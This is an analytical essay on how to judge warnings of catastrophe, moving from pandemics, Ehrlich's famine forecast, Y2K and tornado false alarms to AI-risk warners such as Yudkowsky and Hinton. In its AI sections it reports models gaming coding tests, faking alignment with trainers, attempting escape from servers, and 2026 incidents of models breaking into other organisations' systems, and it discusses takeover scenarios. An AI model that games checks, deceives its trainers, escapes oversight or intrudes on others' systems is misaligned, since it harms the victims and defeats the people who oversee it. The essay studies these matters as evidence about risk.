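The book's warning about pandemics did much better. COVID-19 began to spread less than three years after publication and killed millions of people. Laurie Garrett's website mentions that *Warnings* named her as a Cassandra, and she has a good claim to the title on this subject. However, her success is weaker evidence for the test, because another pandemic within a few decades was a fairly safe prediction. Flu pandemics had struck in 1957, 1968 and 2009, and Garrett had been warning about new diseases since her bestseller *The Coming Plague* in 1994.

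The claim that governments were unprepared was more informative, but McCluskey found the chapter vague about it. The chapter quoted well-informed people who called the precautions woefully inadequate, but he would have expected such complaints however good the precautions were. A claim is more useful if listeners can check it. Garrett made one like that in WNYC Studios' *Epidemic Voyeurs No More*, though by then the coronavirus had arrived. She said that public health in the United States is run locally, so one place may have a single nurse and a tiny laboratory while New York has thousands of staff. She also said that the federal disease agency has no power to take charge.

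### The case against self-styled Cassandras

A self-styled Cassandra is someone who claims the name, or whose admirers claim it for her, before events have shown whether her warning is right. InvestmentNews' *Meredith Whitney was wrong — or was she?*, for example, compares Whitney to Cassandra over her warning about municipal bonds and advises readers to act as if she is onto something. Because the Cassandra of the myth was always right, the comparison assumes that Whitney is right without adding any evidence about bonds.

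People who call themselves Cassandras often treat being ignored as a sign that they are right. It would be such a sign only if listeners ignored true warnings at a higher rate than false ones. If people ignore 60 per cent of the 20 true warnings in the same 1,000 and 95 per cent of the 980 false ones, they ignore 12 true warnings and 931 false ones. An ignored warning then has about a 1.3 per cent chance of being true, below the base rate of 2 per cent. If listeners are at all able to tell true warnings from false ones, being ignored is slight evidence that the warner is wrong.

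No one can prove an undated warning wrong, because the warner can always say the disaster is still coming. But many real dangers, such as earthquakes, follow no timetable, and it would be unfair to demand a date for them. A warner can instead give a rate, as Elisabeth Paté-Cornell, a risk analyst at Stanford University, did for the space shuttle. She recounts in *On Signals, Response, and Risk Mitigation* that in 1990 she and a student put the risk of losing a shuttle through heat-shield tile failures at about 1 in 1,000 per flight. NASA thought the estimate too high. A contractor redid the analysis using the one tile lost in 68 flights and got 1 in 3,000. Two more tiles later came off, and the figure returned to about 1 in 1,000.

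In February 2003 the shuttle Columbia broke up on re-entry after debris had struck its left wing. According to Paté-Cornell, NASA had lost the 1990 report and asked her for a copy the day after the accident. She says she had generally not studied the reinforced carbon on the edge of the wing, which the debris seems to have hit first. One accident cannot confirm a rate of 1 in 1,000, but NASA could weigh that rate against the cost of better tiles before any accident, and could revise it as the shuttles flew more missions.

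Paul Ehrlich, a Stanford biologist who specialised in butterflies, predicted famines between 1970 and 1985. "Hundreds of millions of people are going to starve to death," he wrote in an article that the Washington Examiner's *Paul Ehrlich 1932-2026* (2026) quotes. He and his wife Anne then wrote *The Population Bomb* (1968) in "three weeks of evenings", according to Stanford Magazine's *Biologist who warned about population growth*. Famines in those years killed far fewer people than he had predicted, largely because farmers raised food production faster than the population grew. Plant breeders had begun the work behind those harvests before his book came out, so his warning can hardly explain them.

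Ehrlich was the reverse of a Cassandra, because many people believed him and he was wrong. Dorling (2026), in *Paul R. Ehrlich obituary*, writes that his overemphasis on population growth influenced oppressive policies. His career did not suffer much. He appeared in more than 1,000 news and television segments, including over 20 on The Tonight Show, according to the Stanford School of Humanities and Sciences' *Q&A*. When he died in March 2026, he held a named professorship and had won many prestigious awards. Some of this recognition was for his research on how butterflies and plants evolve together, which the failed forecast does not affect.

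Kovarik (2026), in *Remembering Paul Ehrlich*, is more sympathetic, stressing Ehrlich's belief that scientists had a responsibility to speak out. Clarke and Eddy list a sense of personal responsibility among the marks of a Cassandra, but Ehrlich's did not make his forecast any more accurate.

### Averted disasters

Some warnings look like false alarms because people heeded them and averted the disaster. The usual example is the Y2K bug. Many computer programs stored the year as two digits and might have read 2000 as 1900. Some experts warned that banks, power grids and other systems could fail when the date changed. Governments and companies spent hundreds of billions of dollars on repairs, and very little went wrong. McCluskey lists both Y2K and the population bomb among the failed warnings that *Warnings* discusses.

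People still disagree about whether it belongs there. Sceptics point out that countries and small firms that prepared very little also had few problems. Programmers reply that they found and fixed many real faults, and that those who prepared late relied less on computers or received corrected software from their suppliers. The repairs show that the fault was real. But the experience of the unprepared suggests that the general collapse some people predicted was never likely, and that some organisations could have waited to see what broke.

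Whitney's warning may have helped a little, but it is hard to believe that it prevented hundreds of billions of dollars of defaults. State and local governments did raise taxes, cut spending and borrow 30 per cent less in 2011 than in the record year of 2010, and McDonald thinks that at least a few of the new governors were listening to her. But tax revenue was also recovering with the economy, and states had been closing large deficits before she spoke.

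Other averted disasters leave no evidence to examine. Paté-Cornell describes a study of an airline whose maintenance errors occasionally made the flaps and slats on one side of a plane drop during flight. This had never caused an accident, apparently because it had never happened at a critical moment. The airline changed its procedure, and nobody will know whether the change prevented a crash.

Critics of regulation often say that governments waste money on imaginary dangers. For an earlier report on neglected warnings, the European Environment Agency's editors asked industry representatives for examples of needless precautions but received no suitable ones. Hansen and Tickner then collected 88 alleged false alarms by searching the literature and interviewing experts. They accepted a case as a false alarm only if regulators had acted on the warning and later evidence showed, with at least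 67 per cent confidence, that the suspected risk did not exist.

| Hansen and Tickner's verdict | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Real risk | 28 | Acid rain |
| Evidence uncertain or disputed | 32 | Mobile phones |
| Regulators took no action | 11 | MMR vaccine and autism |
| Critics considered only part of the risk | 7 | Nuclear power |
| Reducing one risk would increase another | 6 | Nitrites in cured meat |
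| False alarm | 4 | Saccharin |

The other three false alarms were swine flu, food irradiation and a leaf blight that the US government expected to ruin the 1971 maize harvest.

This is good evidence that the critics had exaggerated, but four in 88 is not a base rate for warnings, because the cases came mostly from a few books and articles attacking regulation rather than from a sample of everything people had warned about. The definition also excludes the claim that the MMR vaccine causes autism, because health agencies never acted on it. That claim was false and led some British parents to refuse the vaccine, so it counts as a false alarm for anyone deciding whom to believe. If all eleven unregulated alarms were false, there would be 15 false alarms and 28 real risks, with 32 cases undecided.

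Hansen and Tickner acknowledge that other researchers might classify some cases differently. For example, they count the flavour enhancer monosodium glutamate as a real risk, although the US Food and Drug Administration considers it generally safe.

### The cost of crying wolf

A false alarm can also make people ignore the next warning, just as they switch off a smoke alarm that is too sensitive. Researchers can measure this effect using tornado warnings, because about three in four issued by the US National Weather Service are false alarms.

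*False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* (Simmons and Sutter, 2009) compares casualties in areas of the country with higher and lower proportions of false alarms. It uses a regression model of tornadoes between 1986 and 2004, allowing for differences such as tornado strength and the length of advance warning. Where the proportion of false alarms was one standard deviation higher, expected deaths were 12 to 29 per cent higher and expected injuries 14 to 32 per cent higher. Simmons and Sutter estimate that a fall in the national proportion over the period reduced deaths by 4 to 11 per cent.

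Casualty figures cannot show what people did when they heard a warning, and surveys that asked them disagree. *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect* (Trainor, Nagele and colleagues, 2015) questioned people within a month of a warning and found that those in counties with more false alarms were less likely to have taken protective action, even though they did not perceive false alarms as more common. *Cry Wolf Effect?* (Lim, Liu and Egnoto, 2019) surveyed about 4,000 adults in the southeastern United States and found that the actual proportion of false alarms in a county did not predict whether people took protective action. Those who thought false alarms were more common were, if anything, more likely to take it.

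Lim and colleagues may have had trouble detecting an effect, because the average proportion of false alarms in their participants' counties was about 87 per cent, and in nearly a third of cases it was 100 per cent. They also relied on what people said they had done. Simmons and Sutter counted deaths and injuries, but an unmeasured difference between regions could explain part of their result. If Simmons and Sutter are right, the earlier calculation leaves out a harm, because acting on the 196 false warnings would make people less willing to act on the 18 true ones.

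## People who warn of catastrophe from AI

*Warnings* included artificial intelligence among its seven unresolved warnings, with Eliezer Yudkowsky as the possible Cassandra. Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the American non-profit Machine Intelligence Research Institute, was among the first people to warn publicly that advanced AI could kill or permanently disempower humanity. In a commentary for the news site GeekWire, Clarke and Eddy asked, "Is Yudkowsky a modern-day Cassandra?"

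Clarke and Eddy explain Yudkowsky's fear that a program able to improve itself may one day become more intelligent than the people who made it. It could then go on improving itself, perhaps very quickly, in what researchers call an intelligence explosion. The resulting superintelligence could be dangerous without hating anyone, because it would pursue its own goals, and people would survive only if those goals happened to leave room for them. Yudkowsky thinks designers must build in something like ethics from the start, because they will not get another chance once the program can rewrite itself. He told Clarke and Eddy that superintelligence could be five, forty or sixty years away, and that by the time anyone knew, it would be too late to act.

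Peter McCluskey thought the book described these concerns fairly well, but his review in Bayesian Investor points out a serious error. The book says that nearly every expert in the field expected an intelligence explosion within seventy years, and most of them by 2040. McCluskey says fewer than half expected one at all. He suspects that Clarke and Eddy confused an intelligence explosion with human-level AI, and says experts were less sure even of that than the book suggests. The error wrongly presents Yudkowsky's warning as backed by an expert consensus.

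### Yudkowsky and Hinton as warners

Clarke's ideal warner is a recognised expert who has data, has never predicted a disaster before and feels obliged to speak. Yudkowsky clearly feels that obligation, since he has devoted his career to the problem. He also has the abrasive reputation that Clarke and Eddy expect. But he is self-taught, he argues mainly from theory, and he predicted a different catastrophe before this one.

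Geoffrey Hinton has the standing that Yudkowsky lacks. He won a Nobel Prize for work on neural networks, the technology behind today's AI, and had no history of raising alarms before he left Google in 2023 and began to warn about AI. He has put the chance that AI will cause human extinction at 10 to 20 per cent, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026). But he has no data from which to calculate that figure, because nobody has yet observed a superintelligence. Ivor van Heerden, by contrast, could model a storm surge against the New Orleans levees. Hinton is also too famous to count as neglected.

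Someone in 2005 who followed Clarke's rule and listened only to acknowledged experts would have ignored Yudkowsky and waited 18 years for Hinton's warning. But other experts had given warnings much earlier. ABC News' *New warnings about the risks of AI to humanity* (2026) reports that the mathematician Alan Turing predicted in 1951 that AI would eventually take control from humans, and that Norbert Wiener gave a similar warning less than a decade later. Both had the credentials, but they had even less data than Hinton.

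### Yudkowsky's failed forecasts

Ben Garfinkel (2022), in *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates*, collected what he considers dramatic and overconfident forecasts by Yudkowsky. In 1999, when Yudkowsky was about 20, he expected nanotechnology powerful enough to destroy the planet to arrive by 2010. In 2001 he apparently believed that his small team would build an AI that surpassed humans, probably around 2008 or 2010.

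Garfinkel's third example comes from Yudkowsky's 2008 debate with the economist Robin Hanson. Yudkowsky imagined a few programmers in a basement finding some deep insights and writing an AI that could reprogram itself. He thought it at least plausible that economic output would then rise by twenty orders of magnitude in little more than a week. Hanson argued that Yudkowsky was underrating the importance of computing power and "content", roughly what is now called data. AI progress since then has depended on enormous quantities of both, which favours Hanson's view.

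Garfinkel thinks the risk from AI deserves extremely serious attention, and he recommends reading Yudkowsky's arguments. But he argues that people should give Yudkowsky's estimate of the danger, which was close to 100 per cent by 2022, no more weight than the estimate of any other clever person who has studied the subject for a long time.

He also calls his examples cherry-picked and says a complete survey would make Yudkowsky look better. His sample is as one-sided as Clarke and Eddy's, but in the opposite direction. Defenders of Yudkowsky add that anyone who opens up a new subject will make some bad predictions, while more cautious people avoid mistakes by saying nothing. That is a good reason to read Yudkowsky, but it doesn't make his percentages more reliable.

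The nanotechnology forecast is the most damaging, because he made the same claim then as he does now, that a new technology will soon kill everyone by default. Still, someone who repeatedly predicts doom can be right eventually, as the Guardian's review of his latest book pointed out in September 2025. People who no longer trust him can still look at the evidence for his warning.

Warnings of catastrophe from AI are harder to check. Pessimists Archive's *Is AI Fear this Century's Overpopulation Scare?* compares Yudkowsky with Paul Ehrlich and asks for the latest date at which Yudkowsky would admit he was wrong. Yudkowsky gave dates when he was young, and they turned out to be wrong. By 2017 he was telling Clarke and Eddy that nobody could give a date. This may be a sensible lesson from experience, but it also makes his warning harder to refute.

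Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the institute's president, have since stated the warning as a conditional in the title of their book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). Somebody could prove it wrong by building a superintelligence and surviving, but nobody worried about the result would want to run that test. Mechanize's *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* therefore asks for predictions about the weaker systems that already exist. Mechanize is an AI company with an obvious interest in the answer, but the request is fair, because nobody can check a theory of how AI develops before it is too late unless the theory makes predictions about today's models.

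In *Will there be warning shots?*, on their book's website, Yudkowsky and Soares list existing models that cheated on coding problems, pretended to share their trainers' aims, or tried to escape from the servers they ran on. They concede that the escape attempts were rare and happened only in contrived laboratory tests. Incidents in July 2026 had real victims. ABC News reports that an OpenAI system hacked into the servers of the AI company Hugging Face, and that three Anthropic models broke into three other organisations during testing. Some observers noted that people had disabled some of the guardrails in these cases.

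These incidents are good evidence that models can act outside the task their developers set, with enough skill to do damage. They do not show that a superintelligence would kill everyone, since a model that had only learned to complete its task by any available means might also break into a server. But outsiders can investigate the incidents, and Colo and Pommey's model suggests that a distrusted expert needs evidence others can check.

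### Earlier doomsayers

Another objection concerns people who warn of catastrophe in general. In Reason magazine, Ronald Bailey compares the fear of AI with the record of earlier doomsayers. Lind (2026), in *‘AI extinction’ is the new Covid panic*, compares it with the reaction to Covid. Palladium's *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse* (2026) examines why so many people are always convinced that technology is about to destroy civilisation. It looks for a common pattern in how such ideas spread, but grants that people should judge each prediction on its own reasoning.

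Yudkowsky and Soares respond in *Aren't people always panicking and overreacting to things?*, another page on the book's website. They agree that people often overreact, then give examples of dangers that were real. Chlorofluorocarbons were destroying the ozone layer until an international treaty banned them. In 1930s Germany, some Jews saw the danger and left, while others dismissed the warnings as alarmist and died. They argue that the only way to tell a real danger from a false one is to look at the details of each case.

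This is true, but a record of false alarms is still a reason to start from a low estimate before looking at the details. That record is weaker evidence about extinction. Every past prediction that humanity would die out by now has been false, but if one had been true, nobody would be here to record it. Failed predictions of famine or economic collapse are more informative, because people would have survived to see those come true.

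### Companies that warn about their own products

Some of the loudest warnings now come from companies that sell AI. Critics say that Anthropic and OpenAI exaggerate the danger to raise their valuations and to invite regulation that would protect them from competitors, according to *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (Axios, 2026). *JD Vance rejects calls to slow AI development* (Sunil, 2026) reports that the US vice-president has called the companies' calls for regulation a "Trojan horse", implying that the warnings themselves are deceptive.

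The computer scientist Cal Newport uses the term "doom trolling" for AI companies' warnings that their own technology could cause a catastrophe. In *Dear AI Companies*, he argues that if the companies don't believe these warnings, they are frightening millions of people to enrich a few shareholders. He thinks it would be just as monstrous if they did believe them and carried on regardless. He wants the companies to behave like ordinary makers of consumer products, who explain the benefits, justify the costs and confirm that they do not intend to cause a catastrophe.

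Yudkowsky and Soares share some of this distrust. In *Isn’t this all just fear-mongering by AI leaders*, they point out that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote in 2015 that superhuman AI was probably the greatest threat to humanity's existence, but did not mention it when he addressed Congress in 2023. A company using fear as advertising would very likely have raised it there. They also say that researchers with nothing to sell, themselves included, gave the same warning years before these companies existed. They told Altman and Elon Musk that founding OpenAI seemed foolish, and advised Dario Amodei, now the head of Anthropic, against his plan to build ever larger models.

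They also say that an executive's motives cannot change how a smart machine would behave. That is true, but motives do affect how far listeners can trust an executive's word if they cannot follow the technical argument, and most cannot. It is sensible to discount what companies say about their products and give more weight to people who lose something by speaking. Even these people are not a random sample, because someone who thinks AI is harmless is unlikely to apply for a job making it safe.

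### What forecasting records show

Forecasting tournaments can compare people who worry about AI with people who do not, on questions that have since been settled. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 169 participants for one such tournament, including experts in fields such as AI, climate and nuclear weapons, and superforecasters, who have a record of accurate short-term predictions. By the time the institute published *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, 38 of the 172 questions had answers.

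Both groups had badly underestimated AI. The table gives the average probability that each group had assigned to what actually happened.

| Result | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY (understanding long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
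| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

People who dismissed the warnings because they thought AI was advancing slowly were therefore relying on a poor forecast. But over all the settled questions, the two groups were about equally accurate, partly because both, especially the experts, had been too optimistic about green technology. Individual forecasters in both groups also failed to beat a simple rule that extended the existing trend.

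The institute also compared participants' accuracy with their estimates of long-term risks, and every correlation was close to zero. The accuracy scores appear to combine all subjects, so they could hide a link between being right about AI and being worried about it. These results give no reason to trust the worried participants more than the unworried ones, or the reverse. Rapid progress makes a powerful AI more likely to arrive soon, but none of the questions were about whether people could control it.

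A later survey suggests that forecasters are raising their estimates of AI's impact. In April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked a panel to rate AI's likely impact by 2040 on a ten-point scale, where 8 is a technology of the century, such as electricity. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports that, among those who had answered the same question nine months earlier, the superforecasters' average rose from 7.50 to 7.89 and the experts' from 7.86 to 8.06.

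The panel also forecast the longest software task, measured by the time a human expert needs, that an AI would complete with 80 per cent reliability by the end of 2026. The experts' median forecast was 3.4 hours. Before the survey closed in May, a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model had already reached 3.1 hours. Yet the experts' median date for AI that outperforms most top professionals at all kinds of desk work, assuming it arrives this century, was 2050, and the superforecasters' was 2047. Many people who warn of catastrophe from AI expect it decades sooner.

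### Are they still unheeded?

People who warn of catastrophe from AI have been widely heard. On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and wrote on X that AI's own developers "earnestly believe that it could kill us all" before the end of the decade. He accused Anthropic and OpenAI, his previous employer, of gambling with people's lives. Axios reported that the post had over 110 million views within days, and Fortune (2026) called it the first AI warning to have truly gone mainstream.

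Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science (research into making AI do what people intend), replied that Coxon was correct. He put the chance that AI will kill all humans within the next decade at over 10 per cent, and said the company did not yet have a plan for making a superintelligence safe. A few days later, Amodei said the industry should slow down. According to ABC News, he warned that without more work on safeguards, swarms of AI agents could be able to seize control of the internet within six to twelve months.

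The public may have been worried already. In the spring survey, 42 per cent of the general public expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next 20 years, compared with 57.5 per cent of the experts. The public was therefore less optimistic than the experts, who are usually pictured as the more anxious group. However, the survey question was not about extinction, and Axios notes that Americans were already turning against AI over jobs, electricity bills and data centres.

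People are more divided over whether to believe warnings about AI. Paul Christiano, who helped develop the method of training AI on human feedback, joined OpenAI's board and its safety committee in September. In November he told an audience in Toronto that there was "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years", according to Forbes Australia's *'Sock puppets'* (2026). Unlike Yudkowsky, he gave a date, so his forecast will look worse if no takeover has happened by the end of 2029, although a high risk is not a certainty.

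The American government is unpersuaded. President Trump said in September that he had no concerns about AI causing extinction (Constantin, 2026, *Trump waves off AI extinction fears, EU wants global rules*). Vance complained of "doomerism" and said that many Americans hear about AI and think of Skynet, the computer system that tries to wipe out humanity in the *Terminator* films. He did accept that the most powerful models pose serious cybersecurity risks, according to IANS's *AI won't become Skynet, says Vance*. When Clarke asked people about asteroids, they also thought of films. A resemblance to a film is no evidence against a danger. The vagueness of the warnings gives Vance a better reason for doubt, and even Axios, which urges readers to take the insiders seriously, admits that nobody can validate them.

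People who believe the warning disagree about how to respond. Yudkowsky and Soares want to halt frontier AI development. Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed banning superintelligence, while Amodei wants slower development with better safeguards. A halt would also be very expensive, and Clarke and Eddy put the chance of action close to zero when a response is that expensive.

Some of the people who listened to Yudkowsky did the opposite of what he now asks. According to The Spectator Australia's *The end is nigh* (2025), he helped introduce the founders of Google DeepMind to their first funder, and Altman has credited him with a critical part in the decision to start OpenAI. Clarke and Eddy's three stages do not allow for this outcome. A warning that a technology could be immensely powerful also promotes it, and may persuade listeners to build it first.

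By December 2026 there had been some action of the kind the warnings called for. Six companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, had agreed with the White House to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December, according to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). Minimum standards for their internal controls are due a month later. The commitments are voluntary. Auditors may catch a company that neglects its own rules, but the commitments do not limit how powerful its models can be.

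Anthropic went further on its own. It delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve security and alignment, as Amodei announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated in *Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'* (2026) that this would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. Anthropic's smaller-scale research and its competitors' work continue during the delay.

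The estimate comes from a model and measures only delay. Six weeks of work on security could be worth much more than a three-day delay if it prevents a theft or exposes a fault. But Clarke and Eddy count a token response as a way of ignoring a warning, and anyone who shares Hubinger's estimate of the danger would find it hard to call a three-day delay anything more than that. As in Colo and Pommey's model, even executives who fully believe the warning have a reason to leave most of the restraint to their rivals.
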